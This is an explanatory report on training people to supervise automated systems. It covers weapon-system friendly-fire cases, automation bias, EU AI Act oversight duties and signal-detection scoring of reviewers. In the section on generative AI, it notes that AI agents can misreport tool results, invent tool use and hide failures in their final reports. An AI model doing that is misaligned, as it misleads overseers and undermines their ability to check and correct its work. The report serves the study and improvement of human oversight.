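# Training people to supervise automation: practice with exceptions, failures and plausible wrong outputs

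## What supervisors of automation do, and why they miss its errors

A supervisor of automation watches, checks or approves the work of an automated system and can step in. Examples include airline pilots during most of a flight, operators in chemical plants, doctors who read a computer's interpretation of a heart trace, and programmers who approve the changes an AI agent proposes. Most of the time the system is right and the supervisor has little to do. The supervisor is there for two kinds of rare event, automation failures and exceptions. In an automation failure, the system gives a wrong output, takes a wrong action or does nothing when it should act. An exception is a case outside the system's normal working conditions that needs human judgement, whether or not the system has failed. Training prepares supervisors for these events, which they almost never see in their ordinary work.

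### Patriot and AEGIS

The US Army and Navy have prepared crews to supervise similar automated weapons in nearly opposite ways. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS both scan the sky with radar, classify what they find as friendly, hostile or unknown, and guide missiles to the target. Both can fire without a human order, and in that mode the crew can only halt the engagement. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the two services trained crews for this role.

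Army guidance of 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Critics of the training said that it drilled routines and gave little exercise in judgement. Patriot had also come out of the 1991 Gulf War with a high reputation, and its operators learned to react fast and trust the system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and three airmen died. (Official counts include a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. That one says little about how Patriot crews supervised their system.)

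The F-18 case shows how little control people can have over an automated system. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by the Army psychologist who led the later work on operator vigilance, describes it in detail. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders put the launchers on standby to give themselves a second look before anything fired, but left the software in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. He did not know, or forgot, that the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and hit the F-18. Hawley thinks the crews in both shootdowns acted as they had been trained to.

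Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he is not a neutral witness, but the official inquiry reached similar conclusions. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Defense Department, found that the Army had taught operators to trust the software, and said a heavy missile attack would require such a design. The war instead involved nine engagements of enemy missiles in a month, amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which acknowledged that officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had declined. The Board also blamed the equipment for distinguishing friend from foe, which performed very poorly, and weak data links that could leave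 a battery almost alone on the battlefield.

The Navy relied more on human judgment. On AEGIS, several qualified sailors share the work of identifying an aircraft, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warns them that the friend-or-foe equipment may be malfunctioning. Yet in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The system correctly indicated a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, in the middle of a fight with Iranian vessels, reported a military aircraft that was descending.

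Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is fail-safe, which seems fair, but their comparison doesn't support much more than that. The manual they quote dates from three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it can't show what that crew had learned. The comparison is still useful because the two disasters involved opposite errors. In the Patriot shootdowns, operators accepted wrong outputs (over-reliance), whereas the Vincennes crew ignored a correct one (under-reliance). Training that only makes people more suspicious of automation may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

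The Army changed its training afterwards. According to Hawley, trainees now face incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the system's classifications. The training barely got longer. Hawley remains pessimistic and says that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

### Six acts

A crew that catches a wrong classification has to do several different things, and it can fail at any of them:

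1. Notice that something may be wrong, including when no alarm has sounded.
2. Check the output against evidence that does not come from the system itself, such as a radio call, a second instrument or the original document.
3. Disagree, which means reaching the judgement that the system is wrong and holding to it, if necessary in front of a superior.
4. Stop the action before it does harm, or more harm.
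5. Correct the output, or do that piece of the work by hand.
6. Recover: undo what can still be undone, find out what else the error touched, and return the system to a known state.

Stopping and correcting often involve a takeover, the moment at which a person assumes direct control from the system. Skill at one act is poor evidence of skill at another. The Vincennes crew had no trouble disagreeing with AEGIS; it had checked badly. In the F-18 case an Army board decided that the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, which would make his error a failure to stop. (Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight.)

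### Bainbridge's ironies

Twenty years before the Patriot shootdowns, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, explained why a supervisor's position is so weak. Her paper, *Ironies of Automation*, is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the cockpit. She used "irony" to mean circumstances that produce the direct opposite of what one would expect.

She argues that a designer who thinks of the operator as slow and unreliable automates everything he can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer can't work out how to automate, an arbitrary set that includes many of the hardest parts of the old job. The operator also has to watch the system and take over when it goes wrong.

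Taking over from automation requires skills that people keep only by doing the work. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years watching may have become a beginner again. He then has trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. He also takes over at the worst time, since something has already gone wrong when he is needed. Knowledge fades along with the hand skills, because people best recall what they use often, and Bainbridge doubted that they would remember classroom theory at all without practical exercises. The operator also doesn't know what the plant has been doing lately. Operators of manual plants would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process,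 but someone who has to act at once on an alarm doesn't have that time.

People are also poor at monitoring automation. Classic vigilance experiments from around 1950 showed that even motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called monitoring the computer's decisions an impossible task, since the computer has the job because it decides faster and weighs more variables than a person can. The operator can't verify its decisions as they come and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

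The half-hour limit applies to supervisors watching near-static displays, not to a doctor who reads forty AI-drafted notes in a morning. The loss of practice is harder to avoid. Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, argued that Bainbridge's problems remained unsolved after more than three decades of research and accident investigations. He also cited an early experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated one.

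Bainbridge concluded that the automated systems that fail least may need the most operator training. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. Because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. She also opposed using artificial failures to keep operators alert, because she thought operators would stop trusting the system. That objection is also relevant to planted errors, which are known errors added to the outputs to test whether the supervisor catches them.

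### Complacency, automation bias and the two loops

Lost practice explains why people intervene badly, but it does not fully explain why they fail to look in the first place. Researchers use two overlapping ideas to account for that failure.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes require. An example is a shopkeeper who no longer compares the card terminal with the till because they have agreed for two years, although a mismatch would cost a week's takings. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring the trait, notes that definitions generally require monitoring below some normative rate. Without such a standard, anyone who missed an error could be called complacent. A person who samples one output in fifty from a very reliable system, where errors do little harm, may be checking the right amount.

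Automation bias means using a system's output in place of one's own search for information and judgement. For example, a traveller might take the platform number from a phone app without checking the departure board. This usually saves time, but it can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the system did not report it, as when a writer sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spellchecker did not underline it. A commission error is following wrong advice from the system or accepting its wrong output, as when a driver passes a sign marking a road as closed and turns into it because the navigation system directs them there. Professionals also show automation bias. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm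 disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe three ways people make commission errors. Some never look at the other evidence, some look at it and discount it, and some go through the usual checks without taking in what the checks show. A trainer who only counts whether people opened the right screens will miss the third.

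The same authors explain how checking rises and falls over time, using two feedback loops. In the first, each correct answer from the system raises the supervisor's trust, so the supervisor puts less effort into checking. If nothing bad follows, the saved effort rewards the supervisor for checking less, and they check even less the next time. The second loop starts with a failure. Even a single one can cut trust sharply, and the supervisor checks more again.

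The rarer a system's errors are, the longer a supervisor can usually go without checking before one occurs. If a system errs independently in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that the next *n* cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an error in one case in twenty, the chance of a hundred cases without an error is less than 1%, so a supervisor who stops checking soon has a chance to learn better. With an error in one case in a thousand, the chance is about 90%, so most supervisors who stop checking will go through a hundred cases in which checking would have found nothing. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes an extreme case, in which people who work with systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of failure.

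The second loop operates only when the supervisor recognizes a failure. A supervisor who accepts a wrong output and never finds out counts it as another success and checks less. This follows from the theory, although Reichenbach and colleagues do not dwell on it. Patriot's history may be an example. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 war, but none was shot down, and the Army came home more confident in automatic mode.

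In their review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and persists despite simple practice. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion may not hold for every kind of training. Warning trainees that the system may fail is very different from failure exposure, in which the system fails in front of them, and experimenters have tested the two separately.

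### What generative AI changes

The Patriot crew had to decide whether the object on the screen was a missile, and that question had a right answer. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), older AI tools mostly gave a single output, such as a risk score, and the supervisor had to decide whether it was correct. A large language model, which generates text in response to a request, may instead return a ten-page memo or a program, and often there is no single correct version to compare it with.

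The model's errors are also harder to see than a broken valve, which shows on a gauge. It can present invented material as fact, in prose as smooth as the rest. This makes it a ready source of plausible wrong outputs, meaning errors that would pass a quick look by a competent person. In studies that Mitchell and colleagues review, users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

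An agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, choosing tools and acting on files, accounts or websites faster than anyone can read. It may call a tool that doesn't exist or misreport what a real tool returned, and the mistake then carries into later steps. Its final report may hide a failure. This especially undermines the second of the six acts, because the supervisor gets most of their information about the work from the agent that did it. Stopping and recovering also get harder when an agent can delete a file or make a payment before the supervisor has understood the plan. Experienced programmers cope by treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do and by assuming that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. These shortcuts are sensible most of the time, which is how the first feedback loop starts.

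### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge. In a position paper with no experiment of its own, they argue that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities needed to do it well. Those abilities are critical judgement, knowledge of the field and a current picture of what the agent is doing. People maintain them by looking for evidence, doubting and working problems through, but the agent takes over much of that work. The person is left with a stream of requests for permission, which soon brings approval fatigue. Experts lose their skills, and newcomers may never acquire them.

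The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate these systems. A tired supervisor approves whatever reads smoothly, so training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next supervisor's checking worse. This loop should be treated as only a possibility until somebody measures it. The claim about fading abilities has more evidence, but much of it comes from people who use AI for their own tasks, such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues treat the user and the overseer as the same person, which is often true of a programmer with a coding agent but less obviously true of someone whose whole job is to review.

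The paper gives three answers to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and that nobody should design around a passing phase. First, a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and following a plan while it runs is much harder than judging a web page. Second, reports of lost concentration and weakened thinking are multiplying, and early brain-recording evidence fits them. Third, agents improve too quickly for people to catch up, and some of the improvements make matters worse. Training for better reasoning, for example, has been linked to more invented tool use.

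The second answer is weak because people's struggles now aren't evidence of whether they will still struggle in five years. The third is stronger, since the next version of a system may fail differently from the one a supervisor has learned. The first is right about the workload, but it leaves out a more basic difference, which is how people learned to distrust a search engine at all.

People learned to doubt search results because they could easily recognise bad ones, such as a page that was off topic or a listing for a shop that had closed. This kind of adaptation depends on people seeing the failures. When a wrong output looks right and its consequences turn up months later in someone else's work, people will instead adapt by checking less.

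## Setting the training goals and scoring the supervisor

When wrong outputs look right, supervisors don't learn from ordinary work which failures they miss. The training designer has to identify these failures first and compile a failure list, which sets out the ways the system can go wrong, the exceptions it can't handle, and what the supervisor should do about each. Without this list, a course tends to end up with a goal like "stay vigilant", which nobody can practise or score.

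### Collecting failures

Incident reports are the obvious place to start, but they mostly contain failures that somebody noticed. Suppose clerks in a benefits office review decisions drafted by an AI system. The office can look at appeals that claimants won, payments it had to recover, and drafts that clerks corrected before the letter went out. Offices often discard these corrected drafts, which are records of near misses. Each source misses some errors. For instance, few people appeal against a payment that is too high, so appeals mostly show errors that hurt the claimant.

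Experienced staff can estimate how many errors pass unnoticed by taking a random sample of approved drafts and deciding those claims again from the documents, without seeing what the system wrote. This is slow, but it doesn't depend on anyone having noticed the errors.

A new system has no history to search, so the trainer has to look elsewhere for examples of failure. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) had three language models label 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They counted an entry as over-reliance only if all three models agreed. The number of such incidents grew as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of the total over the decade. A trainer can use a collection like this for ideas about what kinds of failure to expect, but not to estimate how often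 those failures will happen in a particular office, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported.

### Sorting them by cause

Setting training goals from a collection of past incidents can lead people to train for a repeat of the last accident. A taxonomy makes it easier to see which kinds of failure the collection is missing.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that researchers have defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly to explain how people respond to it. They distinguish three kinds of failure: elementary failures, in which one component breaks; systemic failures, in which equipment, logic and functions interact badly; and breakdowns between the person and the automation. They treat human and organisational slips separately.

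In *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), van Paassen, Landman and colleagues classify failures by the mechanism behind them, which complements Skraaning and Jamieson's categories based on the visible symptoms of design problems. They start from the engineer Jens Rasmussen's three levels of human behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised control, such as keeping a car in its lane. Rule-based behaviour matches a familiar situation to a stored response, such as braking at a red light. Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning from an understanding of how things work when no rule fits. They argue that automation has equivalents of skill and rules but no real equivalent of knowledge, so a person has to supply it. That claim may become less true for AI agents that plan, but it fits most of the systems in their examples.

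Their classification has four kinds of failure:

- A basic failure is a fault in sensing, data, power or moving parts, comparable to a slip in a practised skill. On Qantas Flight 72, the electronics sent some data with the wrong label, and the brief errors slipped past the checks (a design flaw helped them through).
- In a design failure, the system does what its designers built it to do, in a situation they didn't foresee. When a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2024, the cockpit door opened automatically, as intended, and jammed a lavatory door.
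- A coordination failure happens when the person can't see, understand or control what the system is doing. Some cars brake hard for obstacles that don't exist, and the driver has no quick way to override them.
- In a systemic failure, several automated functions interfere with each other. On a Turkish Airlines flight in 2009, the autothrottle cut power as if for landing while the autopilot held the flight path, and the aircraft stalled.

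The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show why a failure list needs more than the name of each fault. When the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted, software called MCAS pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. In both crashes the sensor was wrong. It reported a near-stall from the start of the flight, while the aircraft was climbing and accelerating normally, so anyone watching its signal would have blamed the sensor, but the pilots had no display of that signal. Boeing had expected them to recognise the fault and use an existing checklist, but the bad sensor also set off other alarms and made the instruments disagree. A training exercise with only the nose-down movement would have been much easier than the real event.

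Sorting failures by cause helps the trainer because different causes call for different checks, though a clerk with a wrong figure on the screen doesn't need to know whether a scanner or a rule produced it. Comparing a figure with the original document will catch a basic failure, but not a design failure in which the figure is right and the rule is out of date. In a systemic failure, two tools may agree because both used the same bad data, and a trainee has to learn not to count that as two pieces of evidence. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), a commentary on Skraaning and Jamieson's paper, expresses doubt that a taxonomy directly improves anyone's understanding of how to prevent failures, though it may help people identify hazards when they test a system, which is close to building a failure list.

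### A list for a benefits clerk

Suppose the clerk's system reads a claimant's documents and drafts a decision on housing benefit, which the clerk can approve, change or hold. The table, an invented example, ranks problems by how many weeks of benefit claimants lose per 10,000 claims because clerks didn't notice the problem. Each figure is the number of times the problem happens per 10,000 claims, multiplied by the weeks of benefit lost each time and the share of cases that clerks miss.

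| Failure or exception | Cases per 10,000 | Weeks lost per case | Share missed | Weeks lost unnoticed | What the clerk should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim with a missing payslip sits in a queue and never produces a draft (coordination) | 30 | 6 | 90% | 162 | Compare the claims received with the drafts produced, and process the missing ones by hand |
| The draft relies on a letter that isn't in the file (design) | 20 | 8 | 60% | 96 | Open every document the draft cites; if one is missing, reject the draft and report it |
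| The draft applies last year's income limit (design) | 60 | 3 | 50% | 90 | Check the limit against the current table, and hold other drafts from the same batch |
| A fraud tool flags a figure that the system misread, and the draft cites the flag as evidence (systemic) | 5 | 10 | 90% | 45 | Trace the flag to the original document, cancel it, and look for other claims it affected |
| The scanner adds a digit to a wage (basic) | 40 | 3 | 30% | 36 | Compare the wage with the payslip and recalculate |
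| The system sends the letter at a deadline while the clerk is still checking (coordination) | 10 | 5 | 50% | 25 | Place a hold before a long check; if the letter has gone, withdraw it and call the claimant |
| The draft refuses a claimant in a women's refuge because many households share the address (exception) | 5 | 10 | 40% | 20 | Take the claim out of the system and decide it by hand |

The outdated income limit is the most frequent problem, but the silent queue ranks first because clerks almost never notice it. Reading drafts more carefully wouldn't help, since there is no draft to read. A course that only taught clerks to judge drafts would leave out the most damaging item on the list.

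"Design" is the nearest class for the invented letter, because the developers failed to prevent an output their system could produce. The fit is awkward because the taxonomy came from aviation, and when a language model makes something up, no part has broken and nobody designed it to do so.

The ranking alone shouldn't decide the training goals. The supplier can correct an income limit in one update, so it makes little sense to train forty clerks to compensate for that fault. The refuge case ranks last, but an office might reasonably keep training for any problem that can leave a person without a home, whatever its score. The share missed is also the least certain number in the table. If clerks miss 80% of the refuge cases instead of 40%, that item rises above the scanner error. Engineers often rank problems using ratings from 1 to 10 instead of counts, which makes the product harder to trust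 because a harm rated 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one rated 4.

The last column turns the list into training goals, so its entries should be things an assessor can observe, such as whether the clerk opened the payslip, how long the clerk took to place a hold, or how many of the other affected claims the clerk found. "Consider whether the wage is plausible" would be a poor entry because an assessor can't see whether the clerk did it.

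### Problems that training can't fix

Some of the listed failures happen because the supervisor lacks something other than skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful framework for identifying them, developed at a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It treats oversight as a deliberate activity that someone has to assign and organise, and its criterion for good oversight is whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

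A supervisor's work can be divided into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring can fail because the relevant information isn't available, or because the supervisor doesn't detect it or misinterprets it. Intervention can fail because the supervisor lacks the authority, skill or willingness to act, or because no workable action exists at that moment. Training can improve detection, interpretation and some kinds of skill. If a clerk's screen doesn't show the payslip, or the office expects a decision every three minutes, the remedy is a different screen or a lower quota.

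Gaube and colleagues also separate three levels of oversight. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection means finding bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. The most demanding level is synergy, where the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, and the person and system together do better than either would alone. A trainer should decide which level the job needs, because a clerk who can take over a caseload when the system crashes may still be poor at finding one bad draft among fifty.

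The framework also divides oversight among several groups. The clerk corrects individual decisions, developers look for patterns across thousands of them, and compliance staff enforce the rules. A clerk will probably never notice that the system refuses one group of claimants slightly too often, so detecting that problem should be another group's task. Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared formal responsibility, which might lead each to leave the work to the other. They report clearer roles and newly visible risks as benefits, but these don't show that overseers caught more errors.

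### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains one of the more detailed legal statements of what a supervisor must be able to do. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system, from deployers, who use it in their work. Its oversight rules apply to high-risk systems, which include many safety-related products and a list of sensitive uses. That list includes tools that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, so the clerk's system would normally count as high-risk.

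The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
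- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

These abilities cover much of what a supervisor does to notice problems, disagree with the system, stop it and correct errors. The list doesn't include checking an output against evidence from outside the system, or finding out what else an error has affected. However, for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the article requires two competent and trained people to confirm each match separately, with possible exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum work.

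The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. If deployers have reason to think a system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the regulator. This is a good reason to include reporting among the clerk's expected actions, since the office can't meet that duty if clerks fix bad drafts without telling anyone. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where they control them, and those logs are another place to look for near misses.

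None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2027 and 2028. The delay is 16 months for the list of sensitive uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The duties therefore start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses, including the benefits office, and on 2 August 2028 for the products.

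Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies and covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. The Omnibus weakened it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the old and new versions together. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Now they must take measures to support its development, but don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that strict duties would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller firms in particular. KI-Campus, a German platform for AI courses, welcomed the duty's survival in its *EU AI Act* (2026).

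The Act leaves almost everything about the training to the people who run it. These articles set no hours, content, test, pass mark or refresher interval, and they don't require trainees to see the system fail. Article 26 also lets deployers organise their own resources as they choose when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. Technical standards may eventually add detail, but they are late, and the delay was one of the reasons for the Omnibus.

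Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find the rule on automation bias particularly weak. It requires the provider to enable the overseer to be aware of the bias, but the bias arises while the overseer is working for the deployer, under the deployer's deadlines. A regulator would also have trouble proving that the bias had occurred, because many decisions have no agreed right answer to compare with the one the overseer accepted. They want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and both providers and deployers to be held responsible for it. A provider could plausibly argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough to make someone aware. Awareness alone is close to useless as a training goal, because warnings and instructions have done little to reduce automation bias in experiments.

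### Scoring what the supervisor catches

Suppose a trainee reviews 200 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Counting only the wrong outputs caught would give full marks to a trainee who rejects everything. Scoring the percentage of correct decisions would give 90% to a trainee who approves everything, because only 20 of those decisions would be mistakes.

Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates discrimination from the rejection threshold, which these scores mix together. Each output leaves the supervisor with some doubt. Wrong outputs raise more doubt on average than right ones, but the two ranges overlap. Discrimination is the distance between the two averages. The rejection threshold is the amount of doubt at which the supervisor rejects an output. Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring this way.

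The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the supervisor rejects. The function *z* converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.05) is about −1.64. Then:

*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

*c* = −[*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)] / 2

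A higher *d′* means the supervisor is better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. A *c* of zero puts the threshold midway between the two averages. If *c* is positive, the supervisor needs more doubt than that to reject an output, and if it is negative, less doubt is enough.

Before training, the trainee catches 8 of the 20 wrong outputs and rejects 9 of the 180 right ones. The rates are 0.40 and 0.05, so *d′* is −0.25 − (−1.64), or 1.39. The table compares this with the results after two different courses.

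| | Wrong outputs caught (of 20) | Right outputs rejected (of 180) | *d′* | *c* | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 9 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 21 |
| After course A | 16 | 54 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 58 |
| After course B | 14 | 9 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 15 |

Course A doubles the number of errors caught, and a training department that reported only that figure would call it the better course. But *d′* hasn't improved. The trainee is no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones and has simply become more suspicious. Course B produces fewer catches but a real gain in discrimination. It is also the only row that beats approving everything. (The value of *c* falls after course B even though the trainee rejects just as many right outputs as before. This is because *c* counts from the midpoint between the two averages, and the midpoint has moved.)

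The method assumes that doubt follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs. A trainee who catches all the errors, or never raises a false alarm, gets an infinite score, so assessors usually add 0.5 to the numbers of errors caught and false alarms, and 1 to the total numbers of wrong and right outputs. The estimate is rough with only 20 wrong outputs, and even rougher when an employer plants only a handful of errors in real work.

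A trainee can reject a wrong draft for a bad reason, such as disliking its tone. Asking the trainee to mark the fault prevents such a rejection from counting as a detected error. Long AI outputs take more preparation to score because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, they can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. An assessor might divide a memo into separate factual claims and score each one, leaving out matters of opinion.

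### When mistakes have different costs

In the benefits office, a missed error is worse than a false alarm because it may cost a family eight weeks of benefit, while a false alarm takes some of the clerk's time. Counting total mistakes gives both the same weight.

Suppose a missed error does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm. The total harm is 12*k* + 9 before training, 4*k* + 54 after course A and 6*k* + 9 after course B. If *k* is 10, the totals are 129, 94 and 69, so course B is best, though course A still beats no training. If *k* is 30, they are 369, 174 and 189, so course A is best. Course A is better than course B when *k* is above 22.5.

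That still isn't a good argument for course A, because the office could give trainees course B and then tell them to reject at a lower level of doubt. If their *d′* stays at 2.17 and they raise the same 54 false alarms as course A's trainees, they would catch 19 of the 20 errors, and the cost at a ratio of 30 would fall to 84. An employer can, at least in principle, move the threshold with an instruction or a change in incentives, but improving discrimination usually takes practice or better information.

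Which course is better also depends on the share of outputs that are wrong. Practice sessions usually contain far more errors than real work does, since otherwise trainees would spend most of the day approving good drafts. Suppose only 1 output in 100 is wrong at work, and a missed error is still as bad as 30 false alarms. Then 2,000 outputs would include 20 errors, as before, and 1,980 right outputs. Course A's trainees would reject 594 of the right outputs and course B's would reject 99. Measured in false alarms, the total harm would be 714 for course A and 279 for course B, so course B is again clearly better.

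If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, the cheapest threshold under the same assumptions is:

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*) / (*pk*)] / *d′*

For course B's trainees, with *k* at 30, this gives −0.56 when 10% of outputs are wrong and 0.55 when 1% are. Their current threshold is almost exactly 0.55. So a trainee who seems too reluctant to reject outputs in the classroom may have about the right threshold for the job, and an instructor who corrects it could make their work worse. The trainer needs at least a rough estimate of the real error rate before criticising anyone's threshold, and the random sample of re-decided claims can also provide that.

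### Behaviour, outcomes and stated trust

Catches and false alarms measure outcomes. An assessor can also measure behaviour, such as whether the clerk opened the payslip, and attitude, usually by asking how much the clerk trusts the system.

Assessors can measure behaviour more often than outcomes. They can check whether a clerk opened the payslip on every claim, but they can only see whether the clerk misses errors when a claim contains one. A fall in checking can therefore show up months before it causes harm. However, a clerk can open a document without reading it, and one who knows that the office counts clicks can open documents just to raise the count. The two kinds of measure are most useful together. If two clerks miss the same wage error, one who never opens the payslips needs to change that habit, while one who opens them all needs practice at comparing figures.

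Stated trust is a weak test of how much someone relies on a system. Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling, and they note that the relationship between trust and reliance isn't linear. Trust affects what someone intends to do, but so do deadlines, workload and fear of blame. A clerk who thinks the system is terrible may still approve sixty drafts before lunch because the office expects it, while a colleague who thinks it is excellent may open every payslip out of habit.

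An office that aimed for lower trust scores on a questionnaire could also choose the wrong course. Course A made its trainee more suspicious, so it would probably lower stated trust more than course B would. Asking about trust can still help explain a result, for example when clerks say they doubt the system but the logs show that they approve nearly everything. More warnings are then unlikely to help, and the office should probably look at its quota.

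## Letting trainees experience automation failures

The easiest way to prepare supervisors for automation failures is to tell them that the system can fail. Letting them experience failures takes more work, because a trainer has to stage each one at a chosen moment and in a way the trainee can learn from. Most of the evidence on whether the extra work is worthwhile comes from a few laboratory experiments by psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Every participant was told that the system could fail, but only some saw it fail before the test used to compare the groups. The difference between the groups therefore shows what exposure adds to a warning.

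### The spacecraft simulation

The experiments used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a space capsule's life-support system, which Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe in detail in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other cabin conditions within their target ranges. They normally need no help, so the participant mostly watches. Occasionally a valve blocks, leaks or sticks open, or a sensor gives false readings.

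When that happens, a red master alarm comes on and a clock starts counting. The participant has to find the cause and choose the matching repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, and in the meantime the participant controls the damaged subsystem by hand. If the order was wrong, the alarm stays red instead of turning green, and the manual work continues until the participant finds the real cause. Throughout, the participant also has two side tasks, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appears.

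An automated aid called AFIRA raises the alarm when a fault occurs and identifies the cause. Depending on the version, it also lists the necessary actions or carries them out once the participant confirms the diagnosis. The experimenters can make AFIRA miss a fault, which can lead to an omission error, or raise the alarm but give the wrong diagnosis, which can lead to a commission error.

Participants can check the aid's diagnoses at any time, and the experimenters can see whether they do. Tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the last few minutes stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each disappears after ten seconds, so the log records every look. Two to four readings can confirm or refute most diagnoses, though the hardest faults also require a trial intervention in the system. The experimenters listed in advance the readings needed to check each diagnosis, and scored participants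 on the share of those readings they opened.

### Wrong diagnoses and missed alarms

The group's first training experiment had 24 participants. Some of them received wrong diagnoses from the aid during training, while a control group was only told that failures might occur. In the test, the exposed participants checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. It is harder to tell whether they also made fewer errors, because only 21% of all participants, about five people, followed the wrong diagnosis in the test.

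Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), point out that, oddly, the exposed participants in those data looked around the system no more than the others while no alarm was on. They had learned to doubt the aid's diagnoses but still took the absence of an alarm to mean that all was well.

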